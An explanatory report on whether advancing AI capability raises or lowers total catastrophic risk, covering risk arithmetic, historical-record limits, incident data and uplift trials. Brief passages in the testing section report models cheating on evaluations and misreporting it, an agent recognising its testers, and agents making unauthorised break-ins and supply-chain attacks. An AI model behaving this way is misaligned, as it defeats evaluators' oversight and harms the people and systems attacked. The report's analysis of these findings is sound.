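# Can we measure whether AI capability raises or lowers total catastrophic risk?

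## What is being asked, and what would count as a measurement

No validated method exists for determining whether advances in artificial intelligence (AI) raise or lower the total probability of a global catastrophe. The direction is uncertain because the same abilities can increase some risks and reduce others. A system that walks a novice through making a pathogen may also shorten the search for a vaccine, and a system that finds software flaws can help both attackers and the people who fix those flaws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes useful applications in healthcare and scientific research.

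Governments have to act in the meantime, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": early rules may prove ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting for firm evidence may let serious harm happen first. An estimate of whether AI capability raises or lowers total risk would help, but people use "risk", "catastrophe" and "capability" in several senses, and the answer can depend on which sense they pick.

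### The terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid. A capability is something an AI system can do, as measured by tests. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. Whether a capability with a high test score leads to death or injury also depends on whether someone wants to do harm, what they target, and what defences the target has.

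*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Bengio and colleagues combine probability and severity, as does *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024), which adds that if severity is held constant, only probability has to be estimated. This report takes that approach and defines aggregate catastrophic risk as the probability that a catastrophe of a stated size happens, from any cause, within a stated period.

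The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). It offers a workable threshold for the size of a catastrophe, which is the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. It defines an AI-related catastrophe as one of that size directly caused by AI.

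The net effect is the change in total catastrophic risk that a change in AI capability causes, counting both the harms added and the harms prevented. It differs from marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. That definition covers only increases, so it does not clearly apply to a model that prevents more harm than it causes.

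### Three questions that sound alike

The question here is how total catastrophic risk, from all sources, changes as AI becomes more capable. People often cite figures for the size of the risk from AI, or the size of the total risk, as if they answered this question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey illustrates the difference between AI-related risk and total risk. Its median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median expert also gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe from any cause in the rapid case. Determining whether rapid progress makes the world more dangerous overall would also require the any-cause probability in the slow case, because the same progress that adds to AI-related risk may reduce other risks.

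### The arithmetic of two sources

Let *a* be the probability of an AI-related catastrophe over some period and *b* the probability of a catastrophe from any other cause. Suppose the two are independent, so that the occurrence of one has no bearing on the chance of the other. The probability of escaping both is then (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the probability of at least one is

total = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

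The figures below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | *a* (AI-related) | *b* (other causes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance in AI | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| After it, with a modest rise in *a* | 4% | 6% | 9.8% |
| After it, with a larger rise in *a* | 6% | 6% | 11.6% |

In the middle row, AI-related risk has quadrupled, but total risk has fallen slightly. With *b* at 6%, total risk would be unchanged if *a* were about 5.2%. When both probabilities are small, whether total risk rises or falls depends mainly on whether *a* gained more percentage points than *b* lost, so knowing only one of the two changes is not enough to tell.

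A high enough estimate of *a* nearly settles the direction by itself, because the total can never be smaller than *a*. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. On that estimate, AI could lower the total only if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 50%. People who put *a* at one or two per cent must also examine *b* closely.

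The formula's weak point is its assumption that the two kinds of catastrophe are independent. The exact total is *a* + *b* minus the probability that both happen, so it can lie anywhere between the larger of *a* and *b* and their sum. In the bottom row of the table, the range is 6% to 12%. If the same conditions, such as a war between major powers, tend to produce both kinds of catastrophe, the overlap grows. The total could then be below the initial 10.9%, meaning that risk had fallen rather than risen, with the same values of *a* and *b*.

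Total risk is harder to measure when there are many hazards, because it depends on how they are correlated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. If each of those 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. A footnote in the study warns against inferring the higher figure, because participants were not asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

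AI can also raise *b* directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes AI as a possible risk factor, meaning something that need not be a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. In one of the paper's examples, an AI arms race raises the chance of armed conflict. If a nuclear war followed, most people would classify it as a nuclear catastrophe rather than an AI one, so the added risk would be counted in *b*. The split between the two terms depends partly on how we classify catastrophes, which is a good reason to care most about the total.

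### What has to be fixed first

Four choices come before any estimate, and each of them can change the answer.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The same panel's median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. The Delphi study set its threshold between these two, at more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 2026). Its experts gave each of 24 risks at least a 5% chance of reaching that threshold by 2030, even if governments and companies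 make pragmatic efforts to prevent it. The Institute's median expert gave between 0.08% and 1% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. The panels and questions differed, so the gap between these estimates does not measure disagreement.

Whether AI raises or lowers total risk can also depend on how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Suppose AI makes expensive cyberattacks more common but makes the very worst pandemics easier to stop. Total risk then rises if the threshold is $100 billion in damage and falls if it is the death of a tenth of the population. A definition based on deaths within five years can miss harm that builds slowly. Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe could come from smaller disruptions that slowly weaken institutions until an ordinary shock brings them down. Much of that damage would happen before it appeared in any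 five-year count of deaths.

The answer also depends on the time span. Under rapid progress, the Institute's median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If introducing advanced AI carries a one-off transition risk but then keeps the yearly risk from other causes low, total risk can be higher than it would be without advanced AI over the period to 2040 and lower over the period to 2100. The same can happen in models where risk accumulates over time. Two people who agree on every underlying fact may therefore disagree about whether AI raises or lowers total risk if one is asking about the next ten years and the other about the century.

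Capability could be measured by how good the best existing model is or by how widely people use AI, and the two can change independently. At the time of Bengio and colleagues' review, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. If a laboratory trains a much better model and gives it only to a dozen vetted biosecurity teams, the best-model measure jumps, but risk may well fall. If the same model is free for anyone to download three years later, risk may rise even though the best-model measure has not changed since. A single score for the best model is also limited because abilities are uneven, as Bengio and colleagues stress, and a gain in mathematics need not bring the same gain in virology.

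The comparison world, the alternative against which more capable AI is judged, is the choice people most often leave unstated. The Institute's survey contrasts a future in which AI is only a capable assistant with one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, so even its slow case includes capable AI. Beard and colleagues assume "business as usual", in which people go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they allow that economic growth may make global systems more fragile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that total risk is 10% with rapid progress, 11% with slow progress, and 9% in a world that halts progress and spends the money on vaccines. Rapid progress then lowers risk compared with slow progress but raises it compared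 with halting and funding vaccines.

### Measurement, estimate, opinion

Suppose somebody has fixed all four. For their number to count as a measurement, they would need, roughly, a defined quantity, a procedure that others can repeat, a known margin of error, and a check against outcomes.

Flood risk has all of them. Hydrologists take the highest flow that a river gauge records each year, fit a statistical distribution to these peaks, and estimate the flow that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. A second hydrologist with the same records and the same distribution gets the same figure. A short record, such as thirty years, gives a wide margin of error, but hydrologists can calculate it. As Jackson and colleagues observe, actuaries can also compare their models of flood risk with flood records. Out of a thousand gauges, about ten should record a flow above the 1% level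 in an average year. If fifty do, year after year, the method is flawed.

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can refer to a defined quantity, as the Forecasting Research Institute's questions do. A repeatable procedure is harder to achieve, because people who use the same formula can still get very different results if they choose their own inputs. Beard and colleagues cite two attempts to estimate the chance of a pandemic arising from laboratory work on modified influenza viruses, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and one by Fouchier. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

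We cannot check estimates of catastrophic risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes, yet the models are meant to help prevent those outcomes. The net effect of AI capability is even harder to check, because it is the difference in risk between a world with more capability and a world with less, and only one of them will ever exist. A standard statistical test would need roughly eleven thousand independent worlds of each kind to distinguish a total risk of 10.9% from one of 9.8% by counting catastrophes.

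A good theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past events. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how, in 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not. They didn't need past ignitions to count because the physics was well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies respond to more capable AI.

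Without measurements, we have estimates and opinions. An estimate has a defined quantity and reasoning that others can follow, dispute and update, whereas an opinion is a number backed only by the judgement of the person who gave it. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources in a chapter first published in 2020 and found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. Researchers have since built explicit risk models for some AI hazards, so parts of the field now have estimates rather than opinions, but none of the results is a measurement yet.

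### Where people stand

Many people who work on AI risk think that greater capability raises total catastrophic risk. AI creates new routes to catastrophe and, according to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, also makes existing ones more likely. In the Institute's survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The main question is whether defences keep pace. If they usually lag by some years, each jump in capability gives attackers or uncontrolled systems a period of advantage.

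The opposite view starts from the risks that already existed. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and natural disasters all contribute to *b*, and AI might reduce several of them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk from superintelligent AI with natural and other human-made risks, and this argument depends on that comparison. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), a Korea Times editorial, claims that newer models often do better on safety benchmarks than their predecessors even as their capabilities improve. If so, *a* need not rise with capability, although safety benchmarks do not directly measure the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions the kind of benefits people usually cite, including over a million fewer deaths from disease and ten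 more years of life expectancy. Those would be enormous benefits, but they lower total catastrophic risk only if they make a catastrophe less likely.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen grant that AI could be a powerful tool against existential risks, but they state that assessing the net effect is not an aim of their paper, and they discuss the benefits only briefly. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it means their list of harmful pathways is not evidence about whether AI raises or lowers total risk.

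Others think no number here is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that such probabilities do not come from any validated model or method, and that policymakers who are given one should know this. They do not reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is far more worried about AI than they are but has some sympathy for their argument, because scientific standards of evidence let people with very different starting beliefs agree. She also points out that meeting those standards can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, perhaps eighty years before a scientific consensus formed.

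We can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order. If an advance in AI pushed *a* and *b* the same way, we could know the sign of the net effect without knowing the size of either change. The hard case, shown in the table, is when they move in opposite directions, because the sign then depends on magnitudes that nobody can measure.

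## What past events can and cannot show

The usual way to measure a risk is to count how often the event has happened. If a volcano erupted eight times in the last 400 years, the simplest estimate of its yearly risk is 8 divided by 400, or 2%. Eight eruptions is a small sample, so a true yearly risk anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9% would be consistent with the count. Beard and colleagues found that researchers have used such counts for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and solar storms.

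Estimating risk from past events requires some events to count and a process behind them that stays the same. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered, points out that statistics from the past assume an unchanged system, while policies, technology and world politics all change. Global catastrophes meet neither condition, because none has killed a tenth of humanity since the nuclear age began in 1945, and AI systems change every year.

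### What a clean record rules out

If an event has never happened, dividing the number of occurrences by the number of years gives a risk of zero, which is wrong if the event could still happen. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without complications. For such cases, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three. If there have been no complications in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*.

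If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p*, which gives very nearly 3/*n*. If the risk were any higher, *n* years without the event would be less than 5% likely.

With about eighty years since 1945, the limit is roughly 3.7% a year. That excludes very little, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
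|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 85% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

The last three rows describe very different futures, but the record since 1945 is unsurprising in all of them. In a collection edited by Scouras, for example, Hellman puts the yearly chance that nuclear deterrence fails at around 1%. At that rate, the eighty years since 1945 had a 45% chance of passing without a nuclear war, and a child born today is more likely than not to live through one. The same eighty years would also fit a risk of one in 100 million a year, which Hellman compares to that of an extinction-level asteroid and considers acceptable.

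### Telling two low risks apart

Finding the effect of AI is harder still, because it means comparing two rates. Suppose that an advance in AI doubled the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. Over 9,000 years, we would expect nine catastrophes at the lower rate and eighteen at the higher. We could conclude that the risk had doubled if we counted fifteen or more. This test would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect a real doubling about 79% of the time, which is close to the usual standard in statistics.

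So detecting a doubling takes about 9,000 years of records. Telling 0.1% from 0.11% to the same standard would take more than 600,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed.

Capable general-purpose AI has existed for only a few years, which is too short a record for the rule of three. Under the exact formula, five years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 45%. The formula also assumes a constant yearly risk, which does not hold here because AI systems became far more capable over those five years.

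### Survivors write the records

A record with no catastrophes can mislead for a different reason if the event would have killed everyone. Only survivors can look back, so they will never find human extinction in their past, however dangerous their world has been.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a volcanic eruption the size of Toba's, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 500 have the eruption, and people survive in 50 of them. People also survive in the 500 worlds without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 worlds with people in them, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Someone who estimated the risk from these histories would put it at 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

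The error grows as survival becomes less likely. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from the historical record for an event that would certainly kill everyone. Other evidence can sometimes help. For instance, astronomers can look for asteroids directly instead of relying on craters on Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this effect biases estimates from history. What our survival shows about risk depends largely on whether we take our own existence for granted. If we do, we would see a past without extinction at any level of risk, so seeing one is no evidence of safety. Otherwise, the existence of any people is evidence of low risk, because dangerous worlds are less likely to have people in them.

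The dispute matters less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could record it. No catastrophe of that size has happened since 1945, but this is weak evidence about the risk, mainly because the period is short.

### A bound on natural extinction

Prehistory provides a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant extinction rate *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). If the rate were above one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they treat such rates as practically impossible. If they instead exclude rates that would give survival less than a one-in-ten chance, the limit is one in 87,000. Applying the same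 standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated lowers the limit to one in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also examine whether survivorship could have distorted these limits, since extinction rates might be high and humanity might have been lucky to last long enough to develop science. The distortion is severe only if science takes an almost fixed length of time to appear, which they find implausible. Otherwise, if extinction rates were high, most species that developed science would have done so early, before going extinct, and would have a short history. In one of the paper's examples, extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, and the survivors have a record of about 1,000 years. Humanity's record is at least 200 times as long.

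These limits apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over the whole period, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Our ancestors did not live with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so their survival cannot show that those things are safe.

The natural limit still helps estimate *b*, the probability of catastrophe from causes other than AI. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction over a century is at most about 0.1%, so eliminating that risk would lower total extinction risk by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Any large reduction would have to come from making human-made dangers less likely. Natural disasters that kill a tenth of humanity could be much more common than the limit for extinction, because our species could have survived several of them.

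### Near misses and AI incidents

When catastrophes are too rare to count, analysts can count near misses instead. Beard and colleagues describe such an argument by Gordon Woo. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, a century of records will probably contain no impact, and the risk will look lower than it is. Astronomers can improve the estimate by including asteroids of that size that passed nearby. They can do this because they can use geometry to work out roughly how many close passes to expect for every impact, but nobody knows the equivalent ratio for AI.

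In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) accessed outside computer systems without permission several times. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions one case, a hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety engineers use the term "precursor event" for a smaller incident that contains some of the steps of a larger accident. The 2026 cases fit that description because an AI system that escaped human control and did serious damage would probably have to break into other systems.

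These cases show that agents can take that step, but we can't get a probability of catastrophe from them. If there had been five such cases and none had led to a catastrophe, the same calculation as before would let us rule out only a probability above 45% per case. Past cases are also an uncertain guide to the next one because developers fix the faults they discover and agents keep becoming more capable.

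Databases of AI incidents contain many more cases, most of them less serious. The yearly total depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them people report, so a rising total does not necessarily mean that risk is rising. If people report half of all incidents one year and three quarters the next, the total rises by 50% even if the number of incidents stays the same.

Nuclear incident records have the same weakness. According to the National Academies, the Global Terrorism Database lists thirteen events involving radiological weapons, and one person caused ten of them by mailing envelopes to Japanese government offices over three days. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database depends on voluntary reports from member states and is incomplete. Developers hold most of the evidence about incidents involving AI agents, so a company that monitors its agents closely may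 appear to have more incidents than one that hardly checks.

It can also be unclear whether AI caused the harm. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email might have stolen the same money without it. If so, a database that includes the case overstates the harm that AI added. Databases also miss cases in which nobody noticed that criminals used AI, which leads them to understate the harm. When an agent breaks into a system during a badly set up test that gave it a connection it should not have had, investigators may reasonably blame the model, the people who ran the test, or both.

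More use also means more incidents. Suppose the number of users triples while the number of incidents doubles. The rate per user falls by a third, but there are twice as many incidents. We need the rate to judge whether newer models are safer to use, but total catastrophic risk depends on the number and severity of incidents. Running more agents, or running them for longer, likewise raises the number of break-ins.

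Even a complete and accurate incident database would omit the harm AI prevents. If AI helps a laboratory identify an outbreak early, or helps a company repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to record. The number of recorded incidents can therefore rise even while AI prevents more harm than it causes.

### From small losses to large ones

Harford observes that we can see smaller losses of money or life, which might tell us something about larger risks. Some forecasters already estimate the chance of these smaller events. Using them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Beard and colleagues cite work that assumes a power law for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism, in which the number of events with more than *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −*a*. Events ten times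 as large are ten times as rare if *a* is 1, but only about three times as rare if *a* is 0.5.

Suppose a hazard kills more than 1,000 people once a decade. The exponent determines how often it kills more than 800 million, about a tenth of humanity.

| Exponent | Average time between events that kill over 800 million |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 years |
| 0.75 | 270,000 years |
| 1 | 8 million years |

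The longest interval in the table is about 900 times the shortest, and data on small events will not easily narrow that range. With thirty events and an estimated exponent of 0.75, the 95% margin would run from about 0.5 to 1.0, which covers the whole table. An exponential distribution, which one study cited by Beard and colleagues assumes for influenza pandemics, would make very large events rarer still. Even for solar storms, which have left a physical record, one researcher compared his estimate for an extreme storm with another and could conclude only that its probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

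For AI, the data on small losses used in the calculation have all the biases of incident counts. If better reporting doubles the recorded number of small losses, the estimated frequency of catastrophe doubles too. If the data leave out the losses that AI prevented, the result cannot measure AI's net effect on risk.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones is most convincing when both have the same cause. A large influenza pandemic starts in much the same way as a small one. But a thousand cases of AI-assisted fraud are not evidence about the chance of an engineered pandemic, or of an AI system escaping human control. Small events may also make large ones less likely, because they prompt people to improve their defences. And if AI makes small losses more common but helps to contain the largest ones, small losses will rise while catastrophic risk falls.

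Risk estimates based on past events can be too high or too low because conditions change. Beard and colleagues give examples of both from biology. Laboratory safety standards have generally improved, so estimates based on old accident records may be too high. Global travel, crowded megacities and factory farming may make pandemics more dangerous than they were in the past.

### What the study of nuclear war concluded

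Nuclear war is a useful comparison because analysts have studied it for decades, and the physics of the weapons is far better understood than the behaviour of future AI systems. The National Academies committee reviewed methods for estimating the risk but did not make its own estimate. It concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, and the world has changed greatly since then. The committee warned that a figure for the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance".

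The committee could not say whether the overall risk was rising or falling. It noted that new technologies in cyberspace and in orbit offer ways to reduce the risk of conflict but also create new routes to it. Analysts of nuclear terrorism also disagree about whether the danger is growing. Some think that better security for nuclear material and the killing or capture of al-Qaeda and Islamic State leaders have greatly reduced it. Others think that other factors outweigh these gains. As in the disagreement about AI, some changes raise the risk and others lower it, and no one has measured either effect.

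Rough figures might still be useful. Hellman argues that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred would improve the debate, because conceivable rates of deterrence failure vary so widely. One way to get such an estimate is to start with extreme upper and lower bounds and narrow them until the remaining values are hard to rule out. The committee describes this approach but adds that nobody has tested it widely and that it has the usual problems of relying on expert judgement.

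A follow-up report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), says that a reliable analysis must describe, in principle completely, all the ways the present situation could lead to the outcome. This is difficult for nuclear war and even harder for AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failure modes in advance, an assumption that fits a reactor with well-understood parts better than a general-purpose AI system that people use in open-ended ways.

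The committee was more positive about narrow questions, such as how likely a particular border detector is to pick up a given level of radiation. It also found that comparisons between options may be more useful to decision makers than absolute figures. Security analysts, for example, are better at judging which of two nuclear sites is easier to rob than at estimating the probability of a theft at either. Researchers can use experiments to study a similarly narrow question about AI, such as how much a particular model helps a novice with one step in making a pathogen.

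## Tests of what AI adds to a hazard and what it takes away

Researchers can observe what AI contributes to a single hazard through capability tests, uplift trials and field measurements. In a capability test, they give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record whether it succeeds. In an uplift trial, they give the model to some people but not others, and uplift is the difference in how often the two groups complete the task. In a field measurement, they count something in the real world, such as the serious software flaws companies record each month.

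None of these methods measures risk directly. A simulated network has no owner who could lose money, and often no security staff to remove an intruder. Volunteers in an uplift trial don't want to hurt anyone, so the trial can't measure how many people would try to cause harm. Field measurements cover real events, but any claim about how many would have happened without AI depends on an assumption.

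### What a test score leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Those scores measure knowledge, but someone who wanted to make a pathogen would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and time to work unnoticed. Computer security has the same gap between test scores and real threats. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that no existing computer security benchmark connects a score to a concrete threat, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself. Some researchers feed such scores into risk models, which have to fill in the steps between a score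 and actual harm.

A test also stops being informative once models get almost everything right. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this method reached its limit with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. The model succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours. No task in the set is longer than 12 hours, so AISI could not tell at what length the model would start to fail.

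AISI got that result while limiting the model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a length. In its network simulations AISI allows 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. A score therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows, and an attacker may use more.

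Saturated tests can make two models look equal when they are not. Some people concluded from early results that Mythos Preview was no better at cyber tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence and traced this conclusion partly to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, and partly to results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer and harder tests showed a large gap.

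Models can also distort test results by cheating. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably report it when asked. Cheating tends to exaggerate capability, because a model that exploits a weakness in the test environment may appear to have solved a hard problem.

Testers could instead underestimate the danger if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, because it could then hide an ability or act more cautiously than usual. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated computing environment with measures to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, though this does not show that it changed its behaviour as a result.

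In most capability tests, researchers tell the model what to attempt, so the results do not show what it would do unprompted. AISI studies unprompted behaviour separately, and in September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testing can also create hazards. During one routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

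### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether a model's knowledge of biology helps people do biology. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and gave them all four hours of training in how to use language models. They then randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

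Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction except in safety. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately with a pipette, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

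The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial, was completing all three of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, with the largest difference in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and all but one were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group.

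So few people finished that Hong and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, combining the evidence from all five tasks. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%. The same analysis estimates that AI makes completing the sequence of three main tasks only 1.3 times as likely, with an interval that again includes no effect. This is less than the nearly threefold gain that multiplying 1.4 by itself for each of the three tasks would suggest.

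The participants' records suggest why strong test scores did not lead to finished viruses. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what sterile technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

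### What the null result can support

AI may have made a difference despite the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The rates they observed were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The combined estimate is more informative about large effects, since it implies that a tenfold gain on a typical task is very unlikely for these people and models.

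All the models date from mid-2025, and the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Better models could make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and users may get better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst a leading model could do, or of what would happen with tools that automate laboratory work.

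Participants' task was in some ways easier than a real attacker's, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate steps into one project. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A new trial with current models and more participants would reduce some of these uncertainties, but it would not show whether AI would encourage more people to try to make a pathogen.

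### Protection against pathogens

Vaccine researchers routinely use the laboratory skills in the trial, such as growing cells and producing viruses, so an AI system that taught these skills well would help both attackers and defenders. Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. If AI is more useful to experts, defenders should gain more on average, because hospitals, universities and drug companies employ far more biologists than terrorist groups do. But one capable attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, while a defence has to reach millions of people.

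Vaccine development shows why improving one step may not reduce risk much. In 2020 scientists designed the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 within days of the virus's genome being published, yet no regulator authorised one until December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. An AI system that cut the design stage to an hour would have saved a few days, while one that shortened the trials could have saved months. The time from identifying a pathogen to protecting a population is therefore a much better measure of AI's benefit than a count of promising molecules.

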